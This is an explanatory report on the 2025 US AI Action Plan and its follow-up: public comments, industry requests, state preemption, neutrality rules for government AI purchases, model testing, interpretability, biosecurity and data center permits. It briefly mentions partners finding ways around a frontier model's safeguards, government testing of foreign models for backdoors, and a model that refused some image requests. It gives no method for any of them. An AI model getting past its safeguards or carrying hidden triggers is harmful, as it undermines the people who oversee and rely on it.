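# America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and its executive orders

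## How the plan was made and what commenters asked for

America's AI Action Plan is a 28-page policy document that the White House published on July 23, 2025, under the title "Winning the Race". In it, the Trump administration recommends steps for federal agencies to take to keep the United States ahead of other countries, above all China, in artificial intelligence. President Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of the plan.

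On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set out a one-sentence policy (to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance") and gave White House advisers 180 days to turn it into an action plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, collected public comments and drafted the text. Its director, Michael Kratsios, signed the plan with David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser.

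### Legal force and structure

The plan has no legal force of its own. When it was published, Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that OSTP reports are advisory and carry no direct authority over agencies. The three executive orders do bind agencies, within existing law and available funds. They cover data center permits, exports of American AI, and ideological neutrality in the AI that the government buys. Agencies need other authority and funding to carry out the rest of the plan.

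Each of the plan's three pillars is divided into topics, and each topic has a few paragraphs of reasoning and a list of "recommended policy actions", most of them with a lead agency.

- **Pillar I, innovation**, runs from cutting regulation through open models, worker training and scientific research to the government's own use of AI. The recommendations on ideological neutrality are here too, as are those on interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular output.
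- **Pillar II, infrastructure**, is about faster permits for data centers and chip factories, a bigger electricity grid, and enough electricians and technicians to build them. It also covers cybersecurity and the government's response to AI incidents.
- **Pillar III, diplomacy and security**, combines the promotion of American AI abroad with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Its last topics are government testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for national security risks, and biosecurity.

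The White House counts more than 90 actions in the plan, and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counts 103. The actions are unnumbered bullet points, and one bullet can contain more than one instruction. For example, one bullet on the Federal Trade Commission calls for a review of the investigations the commission opened under Biden and, in a second sentence, a review of its final orders and consent decrees. Some other actions are assigned jointly to four or five agencies, so counting those once per agency gives an even higher total.

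The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits the plan's 103 recommendations and lists 7 as completed, 54 as partly implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as not publicly verifiable as of August 27, 2026. "Completed" means that the administration has finished a public administrative output, such as a guideline or a call for proposals, whatever its results. OSTP, for example, carried out the recommendation to ask the public which federal regulations hold AI back just by publishing a notice in September 2025. "Not publicly verifiable" means that the auditors could not confirm action from public evidence, though agencies may have done some of that work without making it public. The two middle categories both cover unfinished work, and the line between them is partly a matter of judgment, so the count of 54 is less certain than the count of 7. The Center's headline,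 that a majority of recommendations have made progress, depends almost entirely on the 54.

Since September 29, 2026, the administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, so the term in later documents does not indicate how capable a system is.

### The comments

OSTP began drafting the plan with a request for information, a public notice in which an agency asks for comments before deciding on a policy. The official record, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), gives the comment period as February 6 to March 15, 2025 and contains 10,068 responses, after officials removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. OSTP published the responses on April 24, three months before the plan.

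*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), used a language model to classify some ten thousand comments. The researchers first compared results from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The results matched about 99% of the time on the type of commenter and about 85% of the time on the commenter's outlook, and the researchers then used Gemini for the whole set because it was much cheaper. The model sorted each comment into one of three groups and gave it up to two of six "worldviews", from "Accelerationist" to "Public Interest AI". It also excluded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one asking for some data centers in Utah. The researchers corrected some errors by hand and closely read 45 institutional submissions themselves.

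That left 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (which includes venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "Civil Society". The last label is misleading because the category includes trade associations, governments and companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, as well as advocacy groups and universities. It also covers every private individual who wrote in, including a Microsoft engineer who commented in a personal capacity.

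The paper's main conclusion is that industry wanted innovation, competitiveness and relief from state laws, while civil society wanted accountability, fairness and democratic safeguards. The detailed evidence about civil society comes from the 11 academic, advocacy and research organizations among the 45 submissions read by hand, not from the thousands of individuals who commented. The worldview labels are weaker evidence. Two models can agree on a label and both be wrong, and the instructions to the model put any emphasis on American leadership in international competition under "National Security Hawk". Because the government had asked how to sustain American dominance, a commenter could get that label just by answering in the same terms.

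The IAPP's analysis shows more clearly what individuals wanted. It separated about 755 comments by companies, nonprofits, academics, professional associations and state or local bodies from the rest, and found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals were worried about copyright infringement in the training of AI models. Carvão and colleagues found a similar concern in the 463 responses to which the model could assign only one worldview. These were mostly hostile to generative AI, and their dominant theme was that it depends on stolen creative work.

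The 755 organizations were more divided. Some shared the administration's focus on speed, and others wanted more federal guardrails. Many asked for AI education, energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and business, and the plan includes measures on all three. A significant number also praised the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and some wanted NIST to become an independent regulator. The White House kept the framework but recommended that NIST delete its references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, although few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority.

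### What five AI companies wanted

The large AI developers agreed most about electricity. Anthropic (2025) expected that training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. OpenAI (2025) wanted a "National Transmission Highway Act", as ambitious as the interstate highway law of 1956, and economic zones with faster permits. It suggested new categorical exclusions to exempt classes of projects in these zones from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) describes a possible shortage of new energy supply as the core near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. Microsoft asked for simpler federal permits, a stronger grid, support for NIST and access to data,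 according to a summary of its filing in Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

OpenAI and Google both asked for federal law to preempt, or displace, state law on frontier models. OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share knowledge of their models with the Commerce Department, through a single "front door" to the federal government, in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. It counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year, and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. Google also wanted a national approach to privacy. Meta, as quoted by Carvão and colleagues, complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment". Anthropic's filing contains no request about preemption.

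The companies wanted the government to support their reading of fair use, the copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI argued that national security was at stake, because Chinese developers will train on everything regardless of copyright and American companies that could not do the same would lose the race. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta went further and asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Anthropic's submission left out copyright, but the company belongs, like the other four, to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use and to reject any compulsory licensing. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, asked for the opposite, writing that AI companies could negotiate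 licenses like every other industry. Platformer found OpenAI's argument exaggerated, and its conclusion does not follow directly, because having to pay for data raises the cost of training, which is different from having no data.

The companies disagreed about models and chips. Meta gives away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It argued that export controls on them would let Chinese developers such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Anthropic recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights". OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, thought the country needed both open and closed ones.

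Anthropic first addressed testing, asking the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI), and give it classified computing facilities and expert staff. Anthropic wanted developers to be required to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged, and wanted the government to first acquire the means to gather that evidence. This was more conditional than the advocacy of mandatory evaluations that Carvão and colleagues describe. OpenAI, by contrast, proposed a "purely voluntary" scheme.

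In their filings, all three companies responded to a Biden rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. Anthropic wanted tighter limits. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. It also asked for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for sale to China. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one. Google objected that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers.

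The table sets these requests beside the plan's text.

| Subject | Main requests | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta: federal preemption | No preemption; agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds |
| Copyright | OpenAI, Google, Meta: protect training as fair use | Nothing |
| Open-weight models | Meta: no export controls; Anthropic: restrictions on certain weights | Release is up to the developer; the government should support open models |
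| Model testing | Anthropic: strong federal testing capacity; OpenAI: voluntary cooperation | Federal evaluation of frontier models for security risks; no general duty on developers to test |
| Energy | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft: faster permits, more grid capacity | New NEPA exclusions for data centers, faster permits, grid expansion |
| Export controls | Anthropic: tighter; OpenAI: more countries in the top tier; Google: lighter burden on cloud providers | Export packages for allies; stricter enforcement and new controls on chipmaking components |

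The IAPP did not find three of the organizations' common concerns in the plan: copyright, a national privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. Trump did raise copyright in his speech on the day the plan was published, saying that enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. Many commenters had wanted a privacy law as a foundation for rules on AI. The plan's closest equivalent to guardrails is its support for evaluations and for research into how models work.

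A commentary from Georgetown Law asked whether the plan was a gift to big tech, since so much of it addresses the concerns of major developers, starting with red tape in the first section. This overlap is poor evidence of who persuaded whom, because the administration had declared its support for deregulation and more energy before the comment period closed, and companies wrote their filings to suit. When companies asked for something awkward, such as a declaration on fair use or a law that only Congress could pass, the White House left it out or looked for a substitute.

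### State AI laws

The plan used federal money as a substitute for preempting state AI laws. Republicans in Congress had just tried preemption. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws as part of the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, three weeks before the plan appeared.

In the full text of the plan, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House says that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but also that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent" laws. It gives no test for either word. The recommended action is narrower than the principle. The Office of Management and Budget is to work with agencies that run discretionary AI-related funding programs to ensure they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's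 rules may hinder the effectiveness of that particular award. The plan also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules obstruct its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The IAPP thought this took the moratorium idea as far as it could go without legislation, though it was unsure whether the funding condition would apply to any existing program. The condition might still work as a warning to state legislators.

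In December 2025 the administration went further with Executive Order 14365, which set up a process to identify state AI policies it might challenge and tied that review to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy. Neither step displaces a state law. An executive order binds federal agencies, not states, so the task force has to convince a judge that each law it challenges conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

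In March 2026 the administration went back to Congress with the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which requested legislation that would include a national AI standard. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the standard would preempt some state AI laws but leave states specified powers, including those over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. This was a more modest request than the moratorium. At the end of August 2026 the Center still listed national rules among the administration's requests to Congress. By then the federal government was prepared to sue states over their AI laws and to consider those laws when awarding grants, but OpenAI and Google did not have the uniform national law they had asked for.

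### Open-weight models and research computing

Besides Meta, commenters from the private sector to academic research bodies praised open models, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), and Mozilla and IBM both opposed export controls on them. The White House also supported open models, for reasons given in AGORA's text of the plan. Startups can adapt an open model without depending on its maker. Businesses and agencies with sensitive data can run one on their own machines, and researchers often need a model's weights to do rigorous experiments. The plan also makes a geopolitical argument that open models could become global standards and ought to be American.

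Most of the recommended actions that follow are about computing power, because a free model is of little use to a laboratory that cannot afford to run or retrain it. Hardly any concern the models themselves. One that does has a Commerce Department agency bring interested parties together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. Meta also got some of the federal adoption it had asked for. In September 2025 it arranged for all federal departments and agencies to have access to its Llama models, as PYMNTS's *Meta Offers Llama to Feds to Speed Government AI Adoption* reported.

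The first of the White House's two proposed remedies was to build up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation program that gives researchers and students access to computing, data and models donated by 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. By the foundation's count, over 600 research teams and 6,000 students have used it, from every state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. The Wilson Center calls this substantial progress, but NAIRR was already running as a pilot when the plan came out, and the totals do not show how much of the use came afterwards.

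The second remedy was a financial market for computing power. Large-scale computing often requires a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. Commodity markets address a similar problem with spot trading, where a buyer pays today's price for immediate delivery, and forward trading, where buyer and seller fix a price now for later delivery. The White House wanted NIST, OSTP and NAIRR to work with industry so that computing power could trade in the same way. A lab could then buy two weeks of computing, or fix next year's price before applying for a grant.

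By August 2026 the government had created no such market. According to the Wilson Center, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements that month to set up platforms that would treat Nvidia's computing infrastructure as an asset for investors. The platforms would help data center builders raise money, but would not by themselves let a university group buy small amounts of computing time.

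## What the plan does about AI models: neutrality, testing, interpretability and biosecurity

### Neutrality in government purchasing

The plan recommends that the government buy frontier large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". President Trump ordered agencies to do this the same day in Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), David Sacks designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, and named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main target.

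*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, gives three examples of the problem. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Pope, when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

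Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle forbids manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also forbids developers from deliberately encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a model can still write a campaign speech on request. A developer can also comply by disclosing the judgments it built in, for instance by showing the buyer the system prompt, the standing instructions a model follows in every conversation.

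The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on December 11, three weeks late. The guidance restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that "woke" appears only in the order's title, and that the rest reads like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts.

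The guidance covers any LLM that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to follow it. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies do not have to apply the contract requirements to free open-source models, though they should check these models against the principles before using them. For image and voice generators, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable". This is a weak rule, because two of the order's three examples are about images.

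A vendor shows compliance mainly with documents. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, user resources such as tutorials, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card summarizing how the developer trained and tested the product. An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, as with a chatbot that serves the public. It might ask what the content filters block, whether any training took place abroad, or whether the developer changed the model to satisfy any government other than the federal one, which would include changes made for state AI laws. The agency can also request the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a poem praising a Republican senator and another praising a Democrat, then compare the two.

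Vought set no passing score and named no benchmark, so each agency decides whether the documents are good enough. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

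Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that these checks are too weak to find bias. The guidance does not specify how much detail a card needs, and it accepts vendors' own test results, although companies can tune their models to do well on popular tests. An earlier budget office memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, but Vought's memo does not mention it for LLMs. Hickok also objects that complaints about a model's output go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. This is a fair point about complaints from the public, but agencies must set up a process for their own staff to report violations.

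Hickok's main example is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a coalition that warned the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing the model's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust denial talking points. Michael Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok found, the administration had taken no such action and was expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but the guidance does give agencies leeway on existing contracts. They need to add the new terms only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so it could operate without the new terms until the spring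 of 2027.

The principles became weaker still when the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government, tried to write them into a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft repeated the order's phrase about DEI. The June draft dropped the phrase but kept the principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It would also give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a violation before they had to pay for a model's removal. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of it, including the principles, according to the FedScoop reporter Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

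GSA released the final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity. In return, the government gained more discretion. It can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that makes a model's output more biased. If GSA ends an order for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the order's value.

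The clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause is looser than the executive order, which still directs agencies to require compliance with both principles in every new LLM contract.

### Whose neutrality?

Hickok worries that the rules will do too little. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), published nine days after the order, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the government is imposing its own viewpoint under the name of neutrality. The administration has firm views on climate change, gender and DEI, and a vague standard lets officials treat disagreement with them as bias. To keep its contracts, a company might block certain topics or instruct its model to treat Trump's executive orders as an authority.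 Such changes could spread well beyond government, because companies build consumer products on the same models. The Center also thinks that threatening to withdraw contracts over a chatbot's viewpoint could violate the First Amendment, but that many companies would give in rather than litigate for years.

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, had already treated a matter of opinion as a matter of fact. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, his office sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta accusing them of disregarding "objective historical facts" because their models had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey was a state official acting outside the federal order, but a federal contracting officer could reason the same way.

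The administration answers that it is acting as a customer. According to the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Under the order, the budget office must also give vendors latitude in how they comply. Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025).

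This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the government is regulating speech in general, since any buyer may ask for accuracy, but a poor one to the charge of one-sidedness. The order calls DEI a destructive ideology, includes concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism in its definition, and names no right-wing dogma. Vought and GSA later removed that language from their own documents, which reduces the pressure on companies to change their models. The Brennan Center had itself acknowledged that companies might just advertise their models as neutral and change little else. The greater risk now is selective enforcement, because GSA can suspend a model without first proving a breach, and the administration kept Grok in use despite a detailed complaint.

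The deletions the plan called for in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) had less effect. NIST listed them among its tasks on the framework's website, but in August 2026 it still described the revision as in progress. The framework is voluntary, so the deletions would not change any company's legal duties.

### Two kinds of testing

The plan has two separate programs for testing AI. The one in Pillar I aims to improve how AI systems are measured. NIST and CAISI are to publish guidelines that help agencies evaluate AI for their own purposes, and CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation are to pay for testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings such as farming, transportation and health care. The plan also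 suggests that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

Some of this work has started. The Wilson Center reports that the foundation has funded testbeds in fields including agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data are valuable because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training, and its score would then partly reflect memory.

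Under Pillar III, CAISI leads national security testing of frontier models, checking whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasons that because American developers are ahead, the risks in their models likely preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI also examines adversaries' models for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. The free speech section of Pillar I gives CAISI the related task of testing Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

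The plan gives CAISI no power to compel a test or block a release. CAISI tests frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, so in practice it needs their consent. The industry had asked for this arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended voluntary programs in which government experts would evaluate models before and after release.

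CAISI can download and test open-weight models without anyone's consent. The Wilson Center cites only evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI has published reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The Wilson Center sees these publications as evidence of a working evaluation program rather than a one-off report. But the public learns nothing from them about the risks of the leading American models, which the plan treats as the earliest warning of what is coming.

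The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results, including in buying AI or protecting critical infrastructure. It suggests that the AI industry's own confusion about what benchmarks mean could be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the plan calls for evaluations without specifying what any agency should do after a bad result. Vought's guidance on buying LLMs does not mention CAISI, so an agency can approve a model based on the vendor's documents. Agencies also learn little from one another's purchases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI.

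The government used a different power, export control, when it wanted to restrict an American model. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic leaders told the White House in March 2026 that the company's new system, Mythos/Fable, was an "unstoppable weapon". In June, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards, the administration temporarily limited foreigners' access to it. Export controls can keep a model from foreign users, but they do not require testing before Americans use it.

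Anthropic had welcomed the testing provisions when the plan came out. It urged the administration to keep investing in CAISI, which it credited with a leading role in developing tests for biological weapons risks, and to concentrate on the most acute dangers. It criticized the plan for doing too little about transparency. Anthropic wanted a national standard that would make leading developers report publicly on their safety testing and on how they manage catastrophic risks. It argued that this would not be too burdensome, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic was therefore asking for a rule it largely followed already.

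### The White House Accord

The administration went further on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by the companies. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

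The plan's only request of developers was to cooperate with government testers. Under the accord, companies must also let outsiders examine how they manage their own risks, which testing a finished model cannot show. The deadlines are awkward because companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The accord also depends on companies' willingness to take part, which is the main weakness of CAISI's testing.

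### Interpretability

America's AI Action Plan, in AGORA's copy of the text, describes the inner workings of frontier AI models as "poorly understood". Engineers know in general how an LLM works, but they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, so they cannot reliably predict what it will do next. The plan presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI. A military commander has good reason not to rely on a system that might behave unpredictably when lives are at stake.

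The plan proposes three remedies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, would run a technology program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, "AI control systems" and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). Several agencies would organize a hackathon where university researchers would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security flaws. OSTP would make interpretability, control and robustness a priority in a new national strategy for AI research and development. The plan sets no budget or deadline for any of them.

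Anthropic, which does interpretability research, singled out this part of the plan for praise and called the three subjects important lines of research. The Wilson Center's review of the plan's first year does not discuss the DARPA program, the hackathon or the research strategy. This omission suggests that these proposals had attracted much less public activity than the testing program, but it is only weak evidence that they do not exist, since the review does not discuss every recommendation individually and defense research is often secret.

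### Biosecurity

The White House expects AI to help cure diseases, but also to give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens. Its main safeguard is to have the companies that sell custom DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) to laboratories check what they are making and for whom. These checks do not involve AI models, so they work wherever the buyer got the design, including from a model that nobody tested.

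To screen an order, the company compares the requested genetic sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible use for it. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, and some laboratories study dangerous ones for good reasons, so a specialist reviews any match and may ask the customer to explain the work. The company then fills or refuses the order, and can report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

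The federal government already encourages screening through its research funding. A 2024 framework requires researchers with federal life sciences grants to buy from providers that attest to following set practices for screening, reporting, recordkeeping and cybersecurity. The framework's weakness is that it relies on providers' own statements that they follow these practices.

The plan would require all institutions with federal research funding to use providers that screen their orders and verify their customers, and would create ways to enforce this instead of relying on voluntary attestation. It would also have OSTP bring government and industry together to work out how providers can share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious. At present, a buyer whom one company turns away can try another, which may not know about the refusal. The requirement would apply only to institutions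 that take federal money, so a privately funded buyer could still look for a provider that does not screen.

President Trump had already called for a new version of the 2024 framework in a May 2025 executive order on biological research. As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center had found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement that the plan requested, and no OSTP system for sharing customer data. It cautioned that some work may not be public. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation here than in defense research, because hundreds of laboratories and their suppliers would have to know about a new purchasing rule to follow it.

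## How the data center permitting order works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on the day the plan came out. The order turns much of the plan's advice on permits and federal land into instructions to agencies. It speeds up federal decisions about large AI data centers and the equipment they depend on, but it does not approve any project or repeal any environmental law.

### Which projects qualify

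The White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, running AI models, simulation or producing synthetic data. One hundred megawatts is roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes.

The order also covers component projects, which include transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations, power plants, chips and networking equipment, and the factories that make such things. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal as power sources, but not wind or solar. It also includes any other "dispatchable baseload" source, meaning one that operators can run when they need it.

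A project of either kind becomes a "qualifying project", eligible for the order's benefits, if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the secretary of commerce.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

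Any facility that meets the definition of a data center project has in effect already met the 100-megawatt test, so the $500 million test matters mainly for component projects. A chip plant or a gas turbine factory can cost far more than $500 million without adding 100 megawatts of load. A secretary can also designate a cheaper component project, since the order sets no criteria for designation. But a 60-megawatt AI data center cannot qualify by designation, because it does not meet the definition of a data center project.

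### Federal money and environmental review

The order directs the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives or offtake agreements (commitments to buy what a project produces). The order provides no new money. Agencies have to look for existing programs that could help.

Under NEPA, a federal agency must consider the environmental effects of a major action, such as issuing a permit or leasing land, before it takes that action. The order gave agencies 10 days to list their existing categorical exclusions, which cover actions that normally have no significant effect, so that other agencies could adopt them for qualifying projects. It also told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones. Exclusions don't help a data center on private land that needs no federal permit, money or lease,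 because it does not go through NEPA.

The order is also meant to keep federal funding from triggering a NEPA review. Financial assistance is not a major federal action under NEPA if the agency lacks enough control over how the recipient uses it. Under the order, agencies presume they lack such control when federal assistance is less than 50% of a project's total cost.

Suppose a developer plans a $2 billion data center and gets a $900 million federal loan. The loan covers 45% of the cost, which is below the order's 50% threshold, so the agency presumes that it does not have substantial control over the project, and the loan alone does not trigger a NEPA review. With a $1.1 billion loan, or 55%, the presumption no longer applies. The agency must then judge how much control it has, and might still conclude that no review is necessary. The 50% threshold comes from the order, not NEPA, so a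 court could reject it.

Even with the smaller loan, the project may need a review for another reason, such as a lease of federal land or a permit to fill a protected wetland. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues wetland permits, follows NEPA procedures when it reviews applications, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and Corps of Engineers publish implementing procedures* (2025).

### Faster permits

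FAST-41, named after part of a 2015 transportation law, is a program for coordinating federal permits on large projects. The Permitting Council, the agency that runs it, can list a qualifying project on a public dashboard with a schedule for its reviews. The order directs the council to move eligible projects quickly from this listing to full coverage, which entitles them to a comprehensive timetable with coordinated management. The agencies that review the projects still apply the same environmental laws and can refuse a permit.

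The order also directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its rules on air, water, toxic chemicals and contaminated land where they affect qualifying projects. The EPA must also identify polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse.

The order also simplifies reviews for endangered species. Normally an agency consults federal wildlife experts about each project that might harm a protected species. For the federal sites that the Interior and Energy departments identify, the order calls for a single consultation on common construction activities over the next 10 years. This could save a lot of repeated work, but an agency has to predict the effects of projects that nobody has designed yet.

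### The wetlands permit

The order is more cautious than the plan about wetlands. Under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a builder needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers to put soil or other fill into federally protected waters. The Corps reviews large projects individually. For types of work that do little harm, it issues nationwide permits, which authorize the work in advance under set conditions.

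According to AGORA's copy, the plan recommends exploring a nationwide permit for data centers. It also recommends that any such permit cover sites the size of a modern AI data center and let builders start without first notifying the Army Corps of Engineers. Trump's order required only a review, within 180 days, of whether qualifying projects needed their own nationwide permit.

When the Army Corps of Engineers (2026) renewed its nationwide permits in January 2026, it added data centers to the examples of commercial development in an existing permit, Nationwide Permit 39, rather than creating a separate permit for them. The examples were never meant to be a complete list, so this mostly confirmed what developers could already do. The Corps kept the requirement for advance notice and the half-acre limit on lost waters, though some commenters had asked it to relax both. A builder can usually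 go ahead if the Corps has not responded 45 days after receiving a complete notice, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026).

Industry still wants a broader permit. In March 2026 the Corps asked the public how to make the program more efficient, and lobbyists for AI data centers, mining and other industries urged it to expand the streamlined permits (Willson, 2026, *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*).

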